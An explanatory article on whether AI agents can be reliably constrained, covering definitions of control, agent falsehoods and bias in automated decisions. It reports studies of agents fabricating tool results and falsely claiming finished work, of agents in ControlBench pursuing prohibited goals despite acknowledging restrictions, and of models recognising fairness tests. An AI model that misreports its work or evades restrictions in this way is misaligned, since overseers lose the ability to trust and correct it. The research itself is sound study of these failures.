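# Controllability of AI agents: whether their outputs can be reliably constrained

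## What it means to control an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result until a task ends. Companies use agents to write code, research questions and handle customer service. Unlike a plain chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent can act on what it finds without further instructions. Much of its value comes from people not having to write out the steps beforehand, but this also makes it hard to say beforehand what it will not do.

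Controllability is the degree to which people can keep an agent's outputs within stated limits and can stop or redirect the agent while it runs. The usual worry is that nobody can yet reliably hold AI agents to limits that would exclude misinformation, biased decisions and unintended consequences.

An airline might put an AI agent on its website to answer questions about its policies, grant goodwill refunds of up to $200 without approval, and change bookings. The agent could misstate a policy, favour some customers over others who have the same complaint, or cancel a connecting flight while changing another flight.

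### The agent loop

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a system as more agentic the more complex its goals and environment are, the more independently it plans and adapts, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition for systems built on language models, excluding those that only answer a single prompt. Under this definition, an agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating this until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition.

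At the airline, one pass through the loop looks like this:

1. A customer types, "Please move my Tuesday flight to the morning." The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, puts this message in front of the model together with the airline's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model generates text. The text is either a message for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as a booking lookup, with the details filled in.
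3. If it is a tool request, the scaffolding runs it against the airline's booking system. The model has no other way of reaching that system.
4. The booking system returns a record or an error, and the scaffolding adds this to the text that the model will read next.
5. The scaffolding calls the model again, now with the longer text. This goes on until the model writes a closing message or the software reaches some limit, for instance on the number of steps.

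An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps it takes in one run. Earlier steps change the environment in which later steps take place, as *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of agent errors, also describes. For example, once the agent releases a seat on the Tuesday flight, another passenger may take it, and the agent cannot then get it back.

Planning makes it harder to check an agent in advance. *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which the model first plans a full chain of sub-tasks and then works through it. Such chains are simple to build, but errors accumulate along them because the agent cannot depart from the plan. Other designs therefore generate only the next sub-task, based on what has just happened. This makes the agent more adaptable, but a supervisor then has no complete plan to read and approve at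 the start.

Syed and colleagues' definition also requires that people check on the agent far less often than it acts. An airline that approved every tool call by hand would have a slow assistant for filling in forms, while one that approved none would learn about mistakes when customers reported them.

"Output" therefore has to mean more than text. The airline's agent makes statements ("you may cancel free of charge within 24 hours"), makes decisions (a $150 refund for one delay, nothing for another) and takes actions (changing a booking). *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats text, tool use and the movements of robots as forms of action. Grouping them is useful in practice because the same error can have different effects. A reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, as Syed and colleagues point out, but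 an agent with access to an account may turn the same error into an action that is difficult to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. If the model misreads the refund rules, it may tell a customer something false or it may refuse the refund, and a limit on only the wording of its messages would not cover the refusal.

### Three senses of control

People who write about controlling AI agents use "control" in at least three senses, and an agent can do well by one and badly by another.

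The oldest sense of control comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. It deals with how to choose a system's inputs to bring the system to a desired state. For a language model, this means finding an input that produces the desired output. The formal version of the problem concerns reachability, meaning which outputs the permitted inputs can produce at all. *When control meets large language models* (2026) argues for applying control-theoretic principles to language models to prevent misleading outputs, and describes work combining the two fields as still at an early stage. For the airline, steering in this sense means finding instructions that get the model to state the baggage rules correctly.

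Controllability differs from alignment, which is the fit between what a system is disposed to pursue and what its developers or users want. A model that an operator can steer toward any behavior can also be steered toward harmful behavior, and the more steerable it is, the more its conduct depends on who writes the input. Controllability also differs from average quality. A model's mean score on a set of test questions describes how it did on the inputs the testers chose. It does not show whether some other input would have produced the correct answer to a question the model got wrong.

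Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, instead call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs by sending it explicit control signals, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody sends one. A control signal is an instruction with authority over the task, such as a rule, a stop order or a change of scope. The usefulness condition excludes agents that avoid disobeying only by refusing all work.

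Suppose a supervisor at the airline discovers that the fare system is quoting wrong prices and orders the agent to halt all booking changes while it is halfway through one. On Li and colleagues' definition, whether the agent is under control depends largely on whether it stops, whether it stays stopped when the customer pleads with it three messages later, and whether it looks for another route to the same result if the software blocks the change tool.

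Measuring an agent's average quality does not help answer these questions. If the test set contains no stop orders, the mean score provides no information about whether the agent would obey one. Li and colleagues make the general point that a system may be "safe in expectation" and still fail to yield to authority.

Controllability is harder to distinguish from alignment, because a properly aligned model would arguably want to stop when its operators tell it to, which would make every failure of control a failure of alignment. Li and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the two are complementary. Alignment shapes how a system behaves by default, while controllability concerns whether it remains subject to authority when the default is unsafe, inadequate or in dispute. The objection has some force, because deference to operators is a disposition that training can strengthen. But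 the airline's supervisor needs the agent to stop whether or not the training worked. An agent can also be controllable but misaligned. For example, an agent whose developers had trained it to pay out as little as possible might still obey every stop order.

The remaining sense comes from standards for automated systems. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set it out in ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200. Controllability there is the "property of an AI system which allows a controller to intervene" in the system's functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. ISO/IEC name two conditions that together achieve controllability:

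- The system can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it. These may be internal parameters or characteristics that an observer can see.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these instructions change its state.

A control point is a part of the system's interface, such as a switch or a function, where someone can apply a control. An "out of control state" is an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". It can result from a broken connection, a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem. Uncertain states also count as unsafe, so if nobody at the airline can tell what the agent is doing, the agent is in an unsafe state, even if it later turns out to have done nothing wrong.

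The specification covers automated AI systems in general, and its condition about states fits language-model agents less well than its condition about control points. The loop has an obvious control point between the model's request for a tool and the scaffolding's execution of that request, where software can pause, refuse or ask a person. For states, ISO/IEC recommend that designers identify a set that qualified people can observe and that last long enough to test. A booking is easy to describe this way, but the agent's next step depends on everything it has read so far in the conversation, which no designer can reduce to a short list of labelled states.

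Intervention in this sense is also distinct from alignment and quality. An agent with a working switch and a clear display could satisfy both conditions even if it were badly disposed or got half its policy answers wrong, while an excellent agent with no switch would fail. ISO/IEC present controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. This is sound, because a person who cannot see or stop a system is not overseeing it, though a person who can do both may still not be paying attention.

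Intervention also has side effects, which ISO/IEC include in their definition of the cost of control. In the rebooking example, an instant stop strands the customer if the agent has given up the old seat but not yet secured the new one.

### How the literature states the concern

In a 2023 survey, Xi and colleagues describe most of the concerns about controlling AI agents. They list hallucination, in which a model produces text that departs from the facts, and biases from training data, which agents could amplify. An attack that causes only errors in text when used on a language model alone could, they add, lead an agent to take destructive actions. They also warn that people, including developers, "might struggle to comprehend, predict, or reliably control" agents, in a passage about machines that might one day surpass human intelligence. The survey thus presents falsehood and bias as existing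 defects, and loss of control mostly as a future danger.

Two years later, the survey by Luo and colleagues names bias in decision-making, the spread of misinformation and privacy as the leading ethical concerns about agents. It also uses the phrase "unintended consequences", but more narrowly than usual, for consequences that fall on people who unknowingly rely on models trained on disputed data. The survey also describes how an attacker who tampers with an agent's plan can cause it to call harmful tools, with unexpected results, which is closer to the cancelled connection. Control is central to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey which concludes that the main problem for designers is shifting from wording prompts to programming and controlling the whole agent, and that the step from chatbot to reliable agent is still unfinished.

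These passages show that the concern is common among people who survey the field, but none of them gives a rate at which agents break a limit, or a rate low enough to count as "reliable". Probably no single threshold would suit every deployment, since an airline can compensate customers for errors with vouchers, while the same error rate could be intolerable in a hospital. Syed and colleagues sort deployments into four tiers by the harm a failure could do, with scheduling assistants well below clinical systems, and argue that safeguards should differ by tier.

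### Why the three harms need different checks

The airline's $200 cap is an easy limit to enforce because the amount is a number in a single tool request, and ordinary software can compare it with 200 before any money moves. The slogan implies that one kind of limit could exclude misinformation, bias and unintended consequences alike, but none of these is a number in a single request that software can check.

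Whether a statement is false depends on the world as well as the statement. Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that they may cancel free of charge within 48 hours, when the airline's limit is 24 hours. Anyone with the current rulebook can tell that the message is false, without knowing what the agent told other customers or which tools it used. They need the rulebook because a rule change can make the same sentence true one day and false the next, so inspecting the sentence alone cannot establish that it is true.

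Bias is a property of many decisions taken together. Suppose the agent gives an average of $140 to customers who complain in fluent English and $90 to those who do not, for delays of the same length. Every refund is under the cap and comes with a plausible reason, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time will approve them all. To find the bias, the reviewer has to compare groups of customers. This requires knowing who belongs to which group and deciding which differences between them (the fare paid, say, or the length of the delay) can legitimately affect the refund. The airline could also rerun a single complaint with only the customer's phrasing changed, but this still compares two decisions, one of which the agent never made for a real customer.

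The cancelled connection differs from the earlier cases. The customer asked for a morning flight. The agent cancelled her old itinerary, which also included her onward flight, and booked the morning one. It had permission for each tool call, and its closing message, "You are now on the 7:15 departure", was true. The harm came from the effects of the whole trajectory. To detect it, someone must compare the bookings before and after and know what the customer wanted left alone. She never mentioned the connection because it did not occur to her that it might be changed. Syed and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent deletes files still in use because they match the word "old".

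Checks on the agent's messages are especially weak against this last harm. When Li and colleagues tested agents on their benchmark, ControlBench, the agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious wording and still made progress towards the prohibited goal.

One incident can have more than one of these properties. If the agent cancels the connection and then assures the customer that her onward flight is unaffected, it has caused an unintended consequence and told her something false, and correcting the message will not restore the seat. A stop order can save the connection if it arrives before the cancellation goes through, but it cannot correct a false answer that the customer has already read. In the case of the refunds, nobody would know to send a stop order until the pattern had shown up in the records.

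## How agents come to state falsehoods

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a policy page that ruled out claims made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked, and a system from 2022 may not have used a large language model.

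In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

Neither system could act on anyone's account, so these are the simplest kind of false statement. In both cases the operator had already published the right answer.

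### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces language models' false statements to both pretraining, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text, and post-training, in which developers refine the model.

For pretraining, they compare producing valid statements with the seemingly easier job of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The examiner counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

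error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The first correction is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text those statements make up. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its fit just by rescaling its probabilities. So if a model gets 10% of the test wrong and both corrections are small, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

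Models do well on such a test when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling largely does. But a person's name doesn't predict their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong, so a model can't reliably give the date unless it appeared in the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such facts are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often. A small airline's deadline for bereavement claims probably appears rarely, like the birthday of someone known only from an obituary, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

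Falsehoods are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". But it would be badly calibrated as a model of language and of little use for most questions.

The theory also defines a fact narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper instead assumes that the training text contains no errors. Neither version fits well when an airline changed its refund rule yesterday, because the old rule is well supported in the training text but is now false.

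Post-training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions of each test. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points. An answer that has probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p exceeds t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

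| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

An answer held at 0.6 confidence is worth giving under ordinary grading but not under the penalty. This argument is convincing, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on an experiment that trains the same model under both rules. It also assumes that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, which is doubtful for current agents.

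### Invented tool results

An agent can look up a fact instead of recalling it, which should help a great deal when the fact is obscure. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. An agent can also go wrong in more places. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* sorts the errors by whether they arise in reasoning, carrying out actions, perceiving the results, memory or communication with other agents.

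An agent may state a falsehood when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance or the status of a flight. The software forced the model to call the right tool, then always returned an unusable result. The main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool could serve according to its description. Under a typical set of operating instructions, Google's gemini-2.5-flash gave false answers to 14.1% of these. In all but one of the false answers, the model invented a value or passed on garbage as the value; in the other, it refused and gave a false reason.

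The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled its failure. It was zero when the result carried an error status, and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the word "redacted" replaced the value. The overall figure therefore depends partly on the mix of failures the experimenters chose. In addition, a larger Google model did the labelling, and people checked a sample of only 30. The difference between signalled and silent failures is too large for either of these limitations to account for it.

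An explicit refusal from a tool may not stop every model from fabricating, though. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar test of four models on 27 tasks, in which the tool returned either misleading partial data or a plain denial. The fabrication rate was 35.2% after partial data and 16.0% after a denial. DeepSeek's reasoning model never fabricated after a denial, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did so 33% of the time.

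Agents sometimes report a tool's result when the tool never ran. The scaffolding is supposed to run each tool request before the model writes anything further. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 wrong runs by proprietary models that contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written the tool request and the final answer together. The scaffolding accepted the final answer and ended the run without running the tool, so the customer would have received the result the model expected. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs under this scaffolding and in 93.5% under its native interface. Better scaffolding would prevent many of these falsehoods without any change to the model.

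### False reports of finished work

People who delegate a task to an agent usually learn what happened from the agent's closing message. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such messages with the actual state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families. In the airline tasks, 393 of 1,797 runs failed. The agent claimed success in 45% of those failures, or about one in ten of all airline runs, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. Agents claimed success in 47% of failures in retail but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result on their own device. This check may explain the difference, but the domains differ in other ways too. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases such as "successfully", and human labels agreed with this classification for 91.5% of a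 sample of 200.

Agents show the same problem less blatantly in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents had written for software developers and compared every claim with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. "Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the evidence but may be true, so this is not the rate of outright falsehoods.

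In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these claims described work the agent had actually done. For example, one agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading the result to the wrong copy of the project.

Two further tests suggest that the rate of false completion claims depends on the model and the setting. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of always-on agents in a simulated workplace, found that GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have completed a task without acting on it in 27.5% of its attempts; the next-worst model did so in 14.8%. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that the experimenters had deliberately disrupted. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in nearly every disrupted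 run, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order status. The message gave the agent some reason to claim success, but the order status would have shown that the message was false.

### Errors that get reused

A model does not remember past customers, so an agent that deals with the same people for months needs a separate store of notes. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several such memory systems on simulated conversations averaging well over a thousand turns per user. The researchers specified what the memory should contain for about 15,000 items, which let them see where each error began. In one example, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her old dislike of them, and the system stores "dislikes parrots".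 Errors tended to arise and accumulate while the systems were extracting or updating notes, and then carry over into their answers. When an agent accurately repeats a wrong note, comparing its answer with its notes will not expose the mistake.

Agents can pass errors to each other in the same way. Developers sometimes have several agents discuss a question, expecting their independent mistakes to cancel out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says they may not, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes and because agents tend to move towards whatever the others appear to believe. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes experiments in which each agent held part of the evidence. Honest groups could piece the facts together, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence substantially undermined them. The honest agents could go on relaying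 its falsehood after it had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but no more likely to agree on the true one.

False statements can also enter the public record, where other systems and people find them. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to a blog post by the software developer Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

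Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and that he had set this task aside for beginners. He acknowledges that a person may have told the agent to attack him. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and, according to The Decoder, claimed that he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. These accounts include no independent confirmation of his claim.

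The clearest falsehoods in the affair came afterwards, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted several sentences that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he guesses that the journalists asked a chatbot for quotations and it made them up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. If Shambaugh's guess is right, this was the same failure that Sethi and colleagues produced in their tests, but here the false quotes reached a large readership.

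### Citations in research reports

Some agents search the web and write long reports with a link after each claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write such reports, then fetched every cited page and used a language model to judge whether it supported the claim. For the leading proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

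More searching made this worse. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, though the quality of the links did not decline. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many passages to combine.

These support rates may be somewhat too low. The software treated a link at the end of a passage as covering all the unlinked sentences before it, some of which may not have been based on that source, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. Results on other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

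*ReportBench* (2025) distinguishes invented sources from real sources that do not support the claim. It gives an example of the first kind, a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cites a nonexistent page for a system that counts bus passengers. A reader can discover that a page doesn't exist by clicking the link, but has to read a real source to discover that it says something else.

### Why truth cannot be checked like a format

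An airline can require every refund message to contain a booking reference, and a few lines of code can enforce this by checking the message alone. To enforce "Say only what is true", the code would also need something to check each claim against. It would need the tool's log for a reported fare, the booking system for a finished rebooking, and the original conversation for a remembered preference. No record would settle the charge that Shambaugh was prejudiced to everyone's satisfaction.

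A checker without the right record tends to judge a message by how convincing it sounds. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and confident closing language misled them. A standard measure of such judgments is the chance that a judge finds a random false claim of success more suspicious than a random true one, so tossing a coin would score 0.5. None of the models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Simple statistical detectors trained on the true outcomes reached 0.83 on tasks outside their training data.

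Yang and colleagues got better results by having a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, compare each claim in a coding report with the agent's records. With guidance on the common types of error, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without the guidance, it caught 60%. So access to the records helps, but does not guarantee that a checker will use them well. The records may also be wrong. In the shop return case, a checker comparing the claim with the agent's log would have found the forged success message and approved the claim.

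### Remedies, and the answers they withhold

The most common remedy is retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. If Air Canada's chatbot had answered strictly from the policy page it linked to, Moffatt would have received the right rule. However, an agent restricted to retrieved documents must decline every question they do not cover, and letting it fill the gaps from memory means letting it guess again.

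An agent that abstains when it is unsure makes fewer errors but also withholds some correct answers. Suppose the airline's agent receives 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.95 in its answers to 60 of them and 0.6 in the other 40, and these figures are accurate. If it answers everything, it will on average get 81 right and 19 wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it answers only the 60 and gets about 3 wrong. It sends the other 40 customers to a person, including about 24 it would have answered correctly. Whether the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs the airline and how long the queue for a person is.

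Abstaining loses far fewer correct answers when the agent had no answer to give. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions requiring the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, false answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks whose standard instructions they examined told the model what to do when a tool fails, so this looks like an unusually easy improvement. Checking answers against tool results can lose more correct answers. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that a monitor of this kind reduced fabrication in all four models, but for Claude Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points while the share of tasks where it recovered from the fault and answered correctly fell by 5.7 points.

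Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), deletes doubtful claims from an answer and puts a statistical guarantee on what remains. To be right 90% of the time, the airline could proceed as follows:

1. Collect the agent's answers to 99 typical questions and have people mark each claim in them as true or false.
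2. Give every claim a confidence score, by whatever method is available. For each answer, write down the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if there were no false claims.
3. Put the 99 numbers in ascending order and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the filter removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make the filter delete more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% with most of the original text kept.

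A stricter guarantee can require the filter to delete much more. For 99%, the cut-off becomes the highest of the 99 numbers, so one confidently stated falsehood in the sample could lead the filter to delete nearly everything. The guarantee is an average over questions like those in the sample, so it doesn't ensure 90% for bereavement fares in particular. It also no longer holds if the airline changes its rules or customers start asking about something else. Long answers can lose a few sentences and still be useful, but a customer who asks only whether she can claim a refund after travelling will get either the answer or a blank.

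## How biased decisions arise and why they are hard to see

A decision to refuse a refund or reject a job application can follow the rules and still be biased. It is biased if changing only something that should not matter, such as the person's name, would have changed the decision.

Auditors look for bias with a paired test. They write two applications that differ only in the name, submit both and compare the decisions. The method comes from labour economics, where otherwise identical résumés received more call-backs under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones (recounted in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, 2026). Language models are easier to test this way than employers, because an auditor can submit thousands of versions and the model does not remember the earlier ones.

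A model may also give different answers to the same application, so the auditor has to compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of asking again. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that an early draft of their study mistook mostly random variation for substantial bias. They gave each application six different names and found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs with the same name. Chance explained nearly all of this, because the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. Even a gap too large to be explained by chance is hard to attribute to race alone, because names that signal race also signal social class.

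### Where the bias comes from

Models learn from text that contains the associations people make between groups and jobs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites early research that found such biases in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meanings of words.

Post-training often relies on people's judgments of which answers are better, and these preferences could bias decisions for or against a given group. The evidence for this is indirect. A model that only reproduced past hiring patterns should disadvantage the groups that employers used to disadvantage. Some audits have found this, but others have found the reverse. Where Morla and colleagues detected a consistent effect in hiring, it was small, and white male names scored lowest. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran,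 2026) cites a study in which the direction of the bias changed between older and newer models. Training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but none of these audits isolates the effect of that training.

Deleting the name does not remove the information it carries, because other details can act as proxies. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

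*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The languages an applicant spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. Résumés with cues for Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues for Malay or Indian women. Asking for reasons did not reliably reduce the gap, and widened it in some models. A language model wrote these résumés with deliberately noticeable cues, so the gaps show how susceptible the models are to such cues but don't measure how much real applicants lose. Employers cannot remove every cue, since some jobs require Malay or Mandarin.

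### Hiring decisions with realistic context

Karvonen and Marks tested whether a model that passes a simple paired test also passes in conditions closer to real hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to interview the person. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a one-line legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

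The gaps in interview rates were close to zero when the prompt contained little else. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size.

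The anti-bias instructions were in place throughout, and one of them forbade discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. The gap still reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top 10% test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. An employer that tested its prompt and later added a sentence about high standards would therefore be relying on a result that no longer applied.

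Changing the model's internal representations worked much better. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for examples signalling each group, then used the difference between the two averages to find a direction associated with race or gender. During screening, software moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction, so that this part of the representation no longer distinguished the groups. The examples were synthetic, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on college affiliations. It typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5.

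Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. The edit also seems to have changed how lenient some models were. Gemma-3 12B recommended 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67% after, a rise of 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the largest racial gap among these models was 11 points, and closing it by raising the lower group's rate would lift the overall rate by only half that, or 5.5 points. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents GPT or Claude does not have.

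### Results on newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups of names showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two would appear significant by chance even if the names had no effect.

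The models also recognised the standard test, in which applications are identical apart from the candidates' names. They ranked such candidates equal every time, and when Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The useful evidence on ranking therefore comes from groups in which the applications also differed in quality, which the models rarely identified as tests. The results rule out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places in hiring, but penalties several times as large could have gone undetected in lending and triage.

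This is good evidence that current models do not react strongly to names alone. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found little or no name-based bias, including with Indian surnames associated with protected castes. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with minimal prompts. Researchers still need to test Karvonen and Marks's finding about realistic context on the newer models, using proxies as well as names.

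### What an agent adds

Unlike a screening model, which receives a fixed file, an agent can decide what goes into the file. If the airline's agent checks past complaints more often when a customer writes broken English, it will find more reasons to refuse these customers, and every reason will be true. Morla and colleagues let models request one more piece of information before deciding, to compare the requests across names. However, their software never supplied the information, so they could not measure how unequal searching would affect decisions.

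The order of a list can also affect what an agent chooses from it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which tested shopping agents in a simulated store, found that moving a product on the page changed how often they bought it. Telling the agents to be price-sensitive made them more so, but significant position effects remained. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates gained about 0.11 places from being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any measured for names. A preference for the top of the list doesn't disadvantage any group if the order is random, but it adds to a group's disadvantage if an earlier search has placed that group lower.

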